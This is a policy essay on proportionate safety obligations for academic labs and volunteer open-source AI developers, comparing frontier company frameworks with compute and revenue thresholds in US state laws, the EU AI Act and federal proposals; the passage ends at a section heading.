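# Proportionate safety obligations for academic labs and individual open-source AI developers

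## What frontier safety frameworks contain and which developers they leave out

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with building a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them. The first appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own, and four more have joined since. Twelve had published theirs by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The companies wrote these policies for organisations with security staff, lawyers and control over who uses the model. University groups, small non-profits and individual volunteers usually have none of these, but they also release AI models, datasets and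 agent software (programs that let a model act on a computer by itself). It is still unsettled what these developers owe the public and who should make sure they do it.

At Amazon, engineers need a hardware security token to access a frontier model. If a test shows that a model has crossed one of the company's danger thresholds, the testing team reports it to a senior vice-president, the Chief Security Officer and the lawyers, and senior leaders decide whether to launch. In a hypothetical academic case, a doctoral student spends a week fine-tuning a model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data, using four processors in her department's cluster. She opens an account at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, writes a one-page description and uploads the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Her model is now open-weight, which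 means that anyone can download, run and modify it, and she cannot get the copies back. Her supervisor may have read the draft paper, but nobody has tested the model for anything except accuracy.

### What the companies promise

METR sorts the contents of the twelve frameworks into nine elements and counts how many companies include each. The counts show only whether an element is present, though some companies cover in one sentence what others cover in several pages.

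Most of the other promises hang on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards, and nine of the twelve companies define some. Anthropic, in version 2.2 of its policy, drew one at a model that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anyone can write such a sentence. The student could paste it into her model's description this afternoon. Finding out whether a model has crossed the line is the expensive part. Anthropic has run trials to see how much a model helps novices, and xAI built its set of restricted biology and chemistry questions together with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. (xAI accepts a model for deployment if it answers fewer than one in twenty of them.)

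Eleven companies promise to protect their weights from theft. Anthropic's stricter security standard covers theft by criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees, among others, and it calls for outside experts to attack the defences. Meeting it takes a security team and a budget for auditors. Protecting weights from theft also makes sense only while they are secret, so a developer whose whole purpose is to publish them has nothing left to protect after release.

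All twelve frameworks describe deployment safeguards, the measures that keep users away from a dangerous ability once the model is in service. Google DeepMind's examples include checking who users are, moderating their accounts, and finding and patching jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. These safeguards work only while the developer keeps the weights private, because every request then passes through the company's own servers. METR points out this limit in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Magic, a start-up building coding models, acknowledges it in its own policy. Even a very large company gives up this control if it publishes its weights. OpenAI's plan for such a release therefore includes fine-tuning the model during testing, to learn what other people could turn it into.

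The frameworks also set conditions for halting. Nine companies state when they would refuse to deploy a model, and eight state when they would stop developing it. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, would restrict deployment if it could not reach the required level of deployment safeguards, and would pause work on the model's capabilities if it could not reach the required level of security. To halt, a company needs somebody with the authority to cancel a launch and enough money to survive the delay. The student needs neither. She can decide not to upload her model, though she may lose publications, so before release this element transfers to her more easily than any other. It does not transfer at all after release, because xAI may cut off user accounts or shut a system down in an emergency, but nobody can shut down a model file that has been copied to thousands of laptops.

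Seven companies commit to capability elicitation, meaning tests that try to draw out everything a model can do. Anthropic tests versions without safety training, because attackers may find a way around it, and considers what fine-tuning, added tools and expert prompts would contribute. Microsoft scales its effort to the resources of the attackers in its threat scenarios. This work requires engineers skilled at getting models to perform, and computing time beyond that used for training. OpenAI treats even its own one-off results as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model. By the same reasoning, a student who spends an afternoon running a public benchmark may find signs of danger but can hardly rule it out.

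Nine companies also specify when they test their models. Microsoft checks models at least every six months for signs that they need closer examination, and Naver, the South Korean internet company, aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance has grown sixfold. Repeat testing requires someone to still be working on the model. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, surveyed 229 first authors and found a median project length of 123 days, so the typical project in the survey would end before Microsoft's first six-month check was due.

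Two of the companies have already set lighter testing requirements for themselves. Magic committed to a full set of dangerous-capability tests only once its models passed 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public test of coding skill. G42 first runs inexpensive benchmarks. If its model scores worse than an outside model that evaluators have already found to be safely below a threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. Both companies were behind the frontier and saw no point in paying for the most thorough tests, and the same reasoning applies to small developers. METR has since drafted a template for less advanced developers, which a later section examines.

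All twelve companies' policies include accountability measures. G42 has a governance board on which its top lawyer sits with the executives in charge of responsible AI and technology risk. Anthropic names an officer responsible for the policy, lets staff report breaches anonymously and plans an outside review about once a year. These measures are meant to ensure that work is checked by someone who did not do it, which a developer working alone cannot arrange. All twelve companies also promise to keep their policies up to date, and OpenAI and Amazon say they will review theirs at least once a year.

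### How the companies score

On paper, the companies themselves only partly meet a high standard. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on risk management. They drew 65 criteria from the way industries such as aviation and nuclear power handle risk, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. Each criterion has a checklist. One covers whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, 50% for a moderate one, and so on up to 100%. One researcher scored three of the groups, a second scored governance, and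 two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best-scoring passage on each criterion would score 54%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Microsoft and Amazon, which can afford large safety departments, scored 18% each, so a shortage of money does not explain the low scores.

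These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card (a short document that states a model's uses, limits and test results) despite committing to share evaluation results. The scoring also does not distinguish a well-designed process from a bad one, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that had been scored. The criteria are also deliberately aspirational, since aviation has had decades to develop its practices and frontier AI only a few years.

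Even allowing for all that, the scores matter for small developers. The median company gets less than a fifth of the available marks for describing the frontier standard, so it would be odd to treat that standard as settled practice that companies follow and volunteers neglect. The low scores are a reason to be careful about applying the standard to small developers, but only a weak reason to ask nothing of them, since the scores could just as well mean that frontier companies should do more.

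### The developers outside

Some of the companies without published frameworks are sizeable. Six firms that signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published a framework when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed nor published one. Those firms could write a framework if they chose to. The student is in a different position because the commitments were for companies and she was not invited to sign.

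Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models on its site, about half of them with fewer than 200 downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traced 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one per user per day for each model. Unaffiliated users made the models behind 38.7% of all downloads, and 33.8% of downloads of models created in the last year of the period. A personal account called Bingsu ranked third among all developers with 5.3%, compared with Google's 6.5%. Many of these users take a large company's model and fine-tune it, repackage it, or quantise it, which means storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Unaffiliated developers may still have money or be paid for their work, and downloads don't measure use. Even so, a safety regime that covers only the companies with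 frameworks would miss a large part of what people download.

University researchers have an institution behind them but often little computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such models, found none from academia. For data on the computing power available to academics, the paper still relies on an April 2024 survey, reported in *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), of 50 researchers at 35 institutions, about 60% of them doctoral students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs (the processors on which AI models train) for days at a time. Only 10% had access to H100s, the newest data-centre chip at the time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The sample was small and self-selected, made up of people who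 answered a call on Twitter, on academic Slack channels and by word of mouth.

Larger and newer sources agree with it fairly well, however. Most projects in the survey by Hao and colleagues used between one and eight GPUs, and the median project had four contributors. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language technology. Of the 2025 papers that reported a GPU count, 35.9% used one or two and only 11.7% used nine or more. The sample includes papers with industry authors, who report more powerful hardware, so academics probably have less than these figures suggest. But authors also underreport what they use. When Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their authors' own accounts, 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than their papers reported.

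What can four GPUs do? The usual measure of a training run is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes, and for a standard language model this comes to roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where the parameters are the weights and a token is a word or a piece of one. Pythia-1B, a small open model, has about a billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens:

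6 × 10⁹ × (3 × 10¹¹) = 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps and estimated from them that four A100 chips, at $19,000 each, would need 18 days to train it. That is several thousand times less compute than the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. But few academics train models from scratch. Between 70% and 80% of the respondents used their GPUs for work such as fine-tuning, running existing models and training small ones. Only 17% pre-trained models, all with under a billion parameters. A fine-tuned model keeps most of the abilities of the model it started from, so we can infer a good deal from the student's four GPUs about what she can spend on testing, but little about what her release can do.

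Academic labs may lack time even more than hardware. Allen and Taufer describe researchers who already act as proposal coordinators, budget planners and "compliance navigators", especially at universities with little administrative support. The same researchers would have to do the safety testing, on the same four GPUs they use for research.

Maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, often do the work as a hobby. In a 2023 survey, 60% of maintainers described themselves as unpaid hobbyists, 23% as semi-professional, and only 13% as professionals who earn most or all of their income from it, according to Tidelift's *Despite increasing demands, most maintainers still don't get paid for their work*. The figure for unpaid hobbyists was also 60% when the same question was asked a year later. But when the questionnaire listed several possible sources of income and let people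 tick more than one, only 47% answered that they received nothing. Tidelift has an interest in the subject because it makes its money by paying maintainers on behalf of corporate customers, and it surveyed open-source software in general rather than AI projects. I know of no reason to think AI volunteers are better paid, but the surveys don't show whether they are.

Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on their projects than unpaid ones. Of the unpaid maintainers, 78% work ten hours a week or less on their projects, while 82% of the professionals work more than twenty, according to DEVOPSdigest's *It's Not Enough to Just Hope for Secure Open Source Software*. Their security habits differ less. According to Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security*, 68% of unpaid maintainers use two-factor login, compared with 76% of paid ones. The gap is wider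 for static code analysis, which scans a program for faults without running it, at 59% against 75%. Volunteers seem willing to do safety work when it is quick. Two-factor login takes minutes to set up, whereas somebody has to read and act on what a scanner finds.

### Two measures of proportionality

Proportionality is the principle that the weight of a duty should match the circumstances. Almost everyone in this debate accepts it, partly because "circumstances" can mean either the risk that a release poses or the developer's capacity to comply, in money, staff, skill and control.

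The rules for large companies already take both risk and capacity into account. METR writes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that protective measures "should scale proportionally with model capabilities", which ties them to risk. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, ties accountability to capacity. Signatories divide responsibility for risk as suits their "organisational complexity" and involve internal and external auditors "if available".

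Whether duties are based on a model's risk or its developer's capacity, a frontier company with a frontier model should have heavy duties, and a student with a program that sorts film reviews should have almost none. The two measures lead to different duties when a student fine-tunes a biological AI model, one that predicts or designs biological molecules, on data about dangerous viruses. The risk may justify expert review before anyone can download the model, but a duty based on the student's capacity would require little more than a paragraph of documentation. The measures also lead to different duties when a large company releases a tool that sorts customer emails, because the company could afford every test in its framework but the tool needs hardly any of them.

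Neither capacity nor risk is an adequate measure on its own. If obligations depend only on capacity, a dangerous release escapes scrutiny because its developer has few resources. If they depend only on risk, the law may demand tests that the developer cannot perform, which in effect bans the release. A ban may be right for a few releases, but it would be absurd for most of the 2 million models on Hugging Face. The choice depends largely on how much harm a small team's release can do and which parts of a frontier framework a small team can carry out.

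There are five competing views on safety duties for academic labs and individual open-source developers. Some people would exempt small developers by law because they think duties designed for large companies would stop their work and add little safety. Others would base duties on what a model can do, whoever made it. A third group would have the researcher's own institution review risky projects, much as universities already review experiments on human participants. A fourth prefers checklists that authors complete themselves, which take few resources but rely on authors to be candid. A fifth would place the duties on hosting platforms and software foundations, because they have staff and a point of control that volunteers lack.

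## The case for exempting small developers by law

Supporters of a legal exemption want the law on severe AI risk to cover only a few rich companies. American legislators have mostly agreed with them so far. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic AI risk since September 2025, and none imposes duties on a student who fine-tunes a model or a volunteer who uploads one. EU law covers smaller models, but it also leaves out nearly everything on Hugging Face.

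### Why leave them out

The main argument is that the danger lies in the most expensive models, where new abilities tend to appear first. Only a handful of companies can pay for those models. A student who fine-tunes an older model produces a variation on something that already exists, so a safety rule would have little to prevent. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, made a similar case in July 2026 for the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill he co-sponsored. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), he argued that not every AI developer should face the same regulation and that the bill rightly dealt with only a "handful of companies". California had already put the idea into a statute, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), whose opening findings set the goal of tracking the most advanced systems while "avoiding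 burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

Compliance also takes a larger share of a small developer's resources. Somebody has to read the law, write the policy, run the tests and keep the records, and much of that work is the same for a developer of any size. If it takes 200 hours, a company with a thousand engineers gives up five weeks of one employee's time. An unpaid maintainer who gives a project ten hours a week, which is as much as most of them give, would spend nearly five months on it and write no code. Volunteers also earn nothing from the release to make up for this work, and the easiest way for them to comply is to stop releasing things.

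If volunteers and labs did stop, the public would lose research that companies have little reason to supply. The non-profit group EleutherAI published copies of each of its Pythia models, saved at many points during training, so that anyone could study how the models' abilities developed. Nobody outside a company can do that with its closed models. Much safety research also needs open weights, because it involves looking inside a model or retraining it, which paid access through a company's servers rarely allows.

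These arguments don't all support the same rule. A government could reduce the cost of compliance by shortening the paperwork or paying for the testing, while keeping the safety obligations. To protect research, it could exempt research and still regulate a hobbyist's release. Only the claim that small releases add little danger supports having no obligations at all, so the case for a full exemption is no stronger than the evidence for that claim.

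### Who the state laws cover

California's law took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which are people or organisations that have trained, or started training, a general model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP of computing. It addresses catastrophic risks, in which a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

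Academic labs are far below California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The four A100 chips in Khandelwal and colleagues' estimate would perform about 10²⁰ FLOP a day, so they would take about a million days, or 2,700 years, to reach it.

A frontier developer with $500 million or less in annual revenue has fairly light duties. Before or when it releases a model, it must publish a report giving its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A model card with those details is enough. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and protect employees who raise concerns. A developer with revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and must publish and follow a full safety framework, summarise its risk assessments and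 disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers.

If a student fine-tunes an open-weight model that a company trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, her version may well be a frontier *model* under California law, because the original training counts toward the threshold. But she has no obligations under the law, because a frontier *developer* must have used that much computing power itself, and she used a tiny fraction of it. Nobody else has to publish a report on her version either, even if she has removed every safeguard the company built in.

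New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now follows California's law closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments replaced a threshold based on computing expenses with California's $500 million revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers face fines of up to $3 million for each repeat violation. Companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

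Unlike California, New York also explicitly exempts universities. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and accredited colleges and universities "in New York state" to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. Under that wording, Columbia University has an exemption that Stanford lacks, even if both release the same model to New Yorkers.

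The exemption changes nothing for now, since no university has trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. If one did, the exemption would matter a great deal, because the $500 million threshold applies to the revenue of the whole organisation. A big research university takes in more than that every year from fees, grants and hospitals. In California, its four-person AI lab would then count as part of a large frontier developer and face the same framework duties as Google. Revenue is a sensible measure of a company's capacity to comply, but a poor measure of a university lab's, because the lab receives almost none of the university's revenue.

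Some lawyers have described a limit on the New York exemption that the amended Act does not contain. Loring (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, wrote in January that universities would keep the exemption only if they did not later transfer their intellectual property to commercial entities. An earlier version of the bill in the New York State Senate did have a clause on transfers. If a developer gave up all its rights in a frontier model, the new owner became the responsible developer, so a university would have kept its exemption and the company would have taken on the duties. The rewrite dropped the clause. Under the current Act, a company that acquires a finished frontier model from a university has not trained it, so the company is not a frontier developer unless it has done enough training of its own to qualify.

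Illinois became the third state to adopt the 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million thresholds when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026. It is also the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has no university exemption, but it defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body. That probably excludes the University of Illinois, which the state runs, and includes the private University of Chicago. The act helps academics more by letting a company share a frontier model with a university for study without first publishing a report, because sharing a model with outsiders mainly for research does not count as deploying it. California and New York make the same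 exception for sharing a model for development or evaluation but do not mention research.

### Who the EU rules cover

Obligations under the EU's AI Act start at a much lower threshold. A developer has to answer up to four questions to find out which obligations apply to her, though most small developers can stop after the first or second.

She first asks whether her model is a *general-purpose AI model*, the Act's term for one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give a rough test: the model used more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute and can generate text, speech, images or video. A model above the compute threshold may still not qualify if it does only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech. Pythia-1B used about 1/55 of the threshold compute. An 8-billion-parameter model would reach the threshold after training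 on roughly 2 trillion tokens, which is far more than the four-GPU lab could manage but feasible for a university consortium with a supercomputer.

A developer who has modified somebody else's model then applies the one-third rule. Under the guidelines, she becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if her modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Where she cannot find out the original figure, she uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. Suppose the doctoral student fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens:

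6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

If the company that made the base model trained it on 15 trillion tokens, it used:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³, so the student used one five-thousandth of the threshold. Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so the comparison depends only on the number of tokens. She would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to become a provider, far too many to reach by accident. Even a developer who crossed the threshold would have to document only the modification. In practice the one-third rule exempts nearly everyone who adapts existing models, which is what most academics and hobbyists do.

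The open-source exemption matters for the few developers who train a general-purpose model themselves. To qualify, they must use a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. They may not charge for the model or otherwise make money from access to it. Developers who qualify do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or an information pack for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for website owners who have opted out of data mining, and publish a summary of the training data on the Commission's template.

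The licence condition excludes licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, as well as those that bar certain groups of users. A lab that restricts who may have its model because it worries about misuse can therefore lose the open-source exemption, while a lab that gives the weights to everyone keeps it. The cautious lab may still qualify for the separate research exemption.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses *systemic risk*, and the open-source exemption no longer applies to it. The provider must notify the Commission, test for and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights. The Code of Practice sets out how to do this, with easier terms for small firms. Below that threshold, the developer of an open model has duties concerning copyright and training data. The EU doesn't require the developer to do anything about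 biological weapons or cyberattacks unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk.

Volunteers who write agent software come under different provisions, because the Act treats a program built around a model as an AI *system*. The Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they serve a high-risk purpose such as hiring, involve a prohibited practice or fall under the transparency rules for things like chatbots and deepfakes. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software security separately. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, its main package of amendments to the AI Act. The proposal was mainly to postpone the high-risk rules, and it left the 10²⁵ presumption and the conditions for open-source models unchanged.

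### What happens when a lab publishes its research

The AI Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing done before a model goes on the market. An academic who trains a model, writes a paper about it and keeps it on the department's servers has no obligations under the Act.

The research exemption is less clear once a lab releases a model's weights under an open licence, because a bank or an advertising agency can then use them the same day. Research is arguably no longer the model's *sole* purpose, and the pre-market period is arguably over too, since the Act's recitals list direct download among the ways to place a model on the market. If so, the exemption ends when researchers share their results, which is a normal part of research.

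The argument is plausible, but it skips the question of whether a release counts as commercial. In EU product law, making something available on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, treats occasional supplies by hobbyists and charities as falling outside a business context in principle. A student's one-off upload looks much more like one of these than like a product launch. A university that releases a series of models with an industrial partner, and hopes to sell related consulting, has a weaker claim to be acting non-commercially. Between those cases, the answer depends on facts such as how regularly the lab releases models and why, so a careful university lawyer can't promise that a release will count as non-commercial.

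The exemption might lapse, but the compute thresholds make that unimportant for almost every academic project. The student who fine-tuned on a billion tokens would still have no obligations as a model provider, because she is 5,000 times below the one-third compute threshold. A lab that trained Pythia-1B from scratch would have none either, because the model is too small to count as general-purpose. Only a lab with a general-purpose model above 10²³ FLOP would be affected, and if it released the model under a fully open licence, it would need a copyright policy and a data summary.

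### A university model above the threshold

Apertus is one of the exceptions. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025 in two sizes. The larger has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The formula leaves out some operations, so the true figure is a little higher. Apertus is at about 60 times the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model, but below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and at about one-sixteenth of the American threshold.

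| Training run or legal threshold | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Training Pythia-1B | 1.8 × 10²¹ |
| EU: rough test for a general-purpose model | 10²³ |
| EU: one-third line for the 8-billion-parameter base model | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Training Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| EU: presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ |
| California, New York and Illinois: frontier model | 10²⁶ |

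The Swiss team did not rely on a research exemption. It released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which meets the EU's open-source conditions, and published a summary of its training data and a document on the Code of Practice alongside the weights. It trained on public data and removed pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, including pages that others had collected before the owners opted out. It filtered out personal information and used a training method that makes a model less likely to repeat its sources word for word. The model's page advises users to filter personal data from the model's output and to update the filter every six months.

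Apertus shows that a university can meet the EU's duties for a large open model, and do so in public, but it is weak evidence about small developers. Its team had a national supercomputer, dozens of contributors and the backing of two of Europe's leading technical universities. Honouring old opt-outs across trillions of tokens is a serious engineering job. A group of four people could not have done it in the 123 days that a typical project lasts, though most groups that size will never train a model large enough to need to.

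### Washington exempts open models

The federal government instead distinguishes between closed and open models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a classified process to measure the cyber abilities of AI models. The order also created a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to the most powerful models 30 days before release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. On 4 August, officials showed leading companies the resulting framework. It defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to people briefed on the meetings and cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Nothing in the framework may be read as restricting open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for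 China* (2026).

This exemption benefits students and volunteers, but also any American company that publishes its model's weights, however rich. Most of the reasons for sparing small developers don't apply to such a company, because it can afford the tests and its model may be as capable as closed ones. *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke*, a 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that open and closed models have different life cycles and security properties, so the same checks would produce paperwork without equal protection. That is true of many checks after release, but it is a bad reason to skip a test before release, when an open developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

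A better defence is that the framework would miss many of the strongest open models anyway. It depends on companies wanting good relations with Washington, and as Axios points out, the Chinese makers of Kimi K3 and Qwen do not. If anyone can download those models, testing a comparable American one protects people less. However, officials seem to consider the matter still open, since they told industry on the same day that they were considering whether to add open-weight models (Mitchell 2026, *SCOOP*).

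The White House has not published the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that much of the industry does not know the thresholds or which "trusted partners" get early access to new models. An exemption helps small developers only if they can tell that it covers them. The doctoral student can be fairly sure that nobody in Washington considers her model state-of-the-art, but a start-up with a strong specialised model has to guess whether its model counts.

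### What Congress might do

Congress could replace this arrangement with binding law. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three proposals under consideration in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act has the clearest record on small developers. It grew out of a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which applied only to frontier developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The state laws have no revenue minimum for their lighter duties. The bill that followed in July tiered its requirements by developer size, and its sponsors said it was for the largest developers and most advanced models. It would also have overridden new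 state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. It would also hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Hashim and colleagues present both as bills for frontier AI but do not give the compute or revenue thresholds that would determine whether the bills could apply to a university.

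Those limits would matter more here than in any of the state laws. A volunteer wrongly covered by a reporting law has to fill in a form, but under a licensing law she could not publish her model until a regulator approved it, and under the liability rule she could owe damages for harm caused by a stranger's copy. A revenue floor like the one in the Great American AI Act would protect her, but not necessarily an academic, because nearly every research university takes in more than $50 million a year.

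### Objections to the exemptions

The usual complaint about all these laws is that compute is a poor measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less compute, and biological AI models can be dangerous well below the thresholds in the state laws. Fine-tuning an existing model is also often the way to make a capable model more dangerous with the least compute. At the speed Khandelwal and colleagues estimated, the student's billion-token run would take four A100s about half a day.

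Defenders of compute thresholds can answer part of this. A developer can calculate her compute before training starts, the calculation is quick, and an outsider can often check it. Those advantages are close to the criteria the California Legislature set for the state's Department of Technology, which must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions. The department must also consider the views of academics and the open-source community. Tests for dangerous abilities do badly on the same criteria because they produce results only after training, and those results depend on the tester's skill. As a further safeguard in the EU, the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk if its abilities or reach justify it.

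This argument is a good defence of using compute to decide which companies must pay for the expensive tests, but it does not help with fine-tuning. A student who teaches a model to summarise court judgments and one who trains it on methods for making nerve agents may both use 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Any threshold low enough to cover either student's model would cover both, along with a large share of the models on Hugging Face. Legislators who want to regulate dangerous fine-tuning will have to define what makes it dangerous.

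Exemptions based on who the developer is have a different weakness. If the law exempts universities but places heavy obligations on companies, a founder with a university post has a reason to train a model on campus and then move it to a start-up. New York's wording limits this a little, since it exempts a university only to the extent that it is doing academic research, and a court might not accept that developing a commercial product qualifies. But the company that receives the model may have no obligations either, for the reason given above. Supporters can fairly reply that nobody will train a 10²⁶ FLOP model at a university just to avoid writing a safety framework. The loophole is harmless as long as frontier training remains this expensive, and the legislature could close it by restoring the old transfer clause.

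Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, is harder to deal with. It lets a team with modest hardware copy part of the capabilities a frontier company paid to develop, and training the copy may take very little compute. The earlier version of New York's bill counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. The rewrite removed that provision, and neither California nor Illinois has one.

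This is a smaller concession to small developers than it looks, because the older text in the New York State Senate put duties only on developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million on frontier models in total. It would not have covered a hobbyist who distilled a model on a rented GPU. Without those limits, the provision could have covered thousands of harmless projects, because hobbyists routinely fine-tune on text generated by commercial chatbots. They copy a style or a skill, and most end up with a model far weaker than the original. A workable rule would have to separate them from the few who reproduce a dangerous ability, and it could not do so based on how they trained their models.

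California's lawmakers promised to spare smaller companies, but they wrote in the same findings that models from such companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk" and that the state may then need further legislation. The compute and revenue thresholds therefore reflect a judgement about 2025, when the law passed. If dangerous capabilities became cheaper to develop, the case for those thresholds would weaken even if small developers stayed small.

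## The case for tying duties to what a model can do

Some people in this debate would base a developer's duties only on what its model can do, regardless of who trained it. If a model could help somebody make a more dangerous virus, the harm would be the same whether the model came from Google, a university or a volunteer. Laboratory biology already works roughly this way. The containment a lab needs depends on the organisms it handles, and a small budget does not exempt it. Supporters of capability-based duties would likewise place heavy duties on developers of dangerous models and none on developers of harmless ones.

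A compute threshold and a capability rule would cover many of the same chatbots, because the most capable ones have usually taken the most compute to train. The choice between the two rules makes more difference in biology, because nobody knows how well compute predicts what a biological AI model can do, as GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out. Rules written for chatbots may therefore miss the biological models that matter most. The developers are different too, with universities producing the vast majority of publicly documented AI models in biology, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. Companies are more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI considers notable, though that group includes the big commercial chatbots.

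### Evo 2

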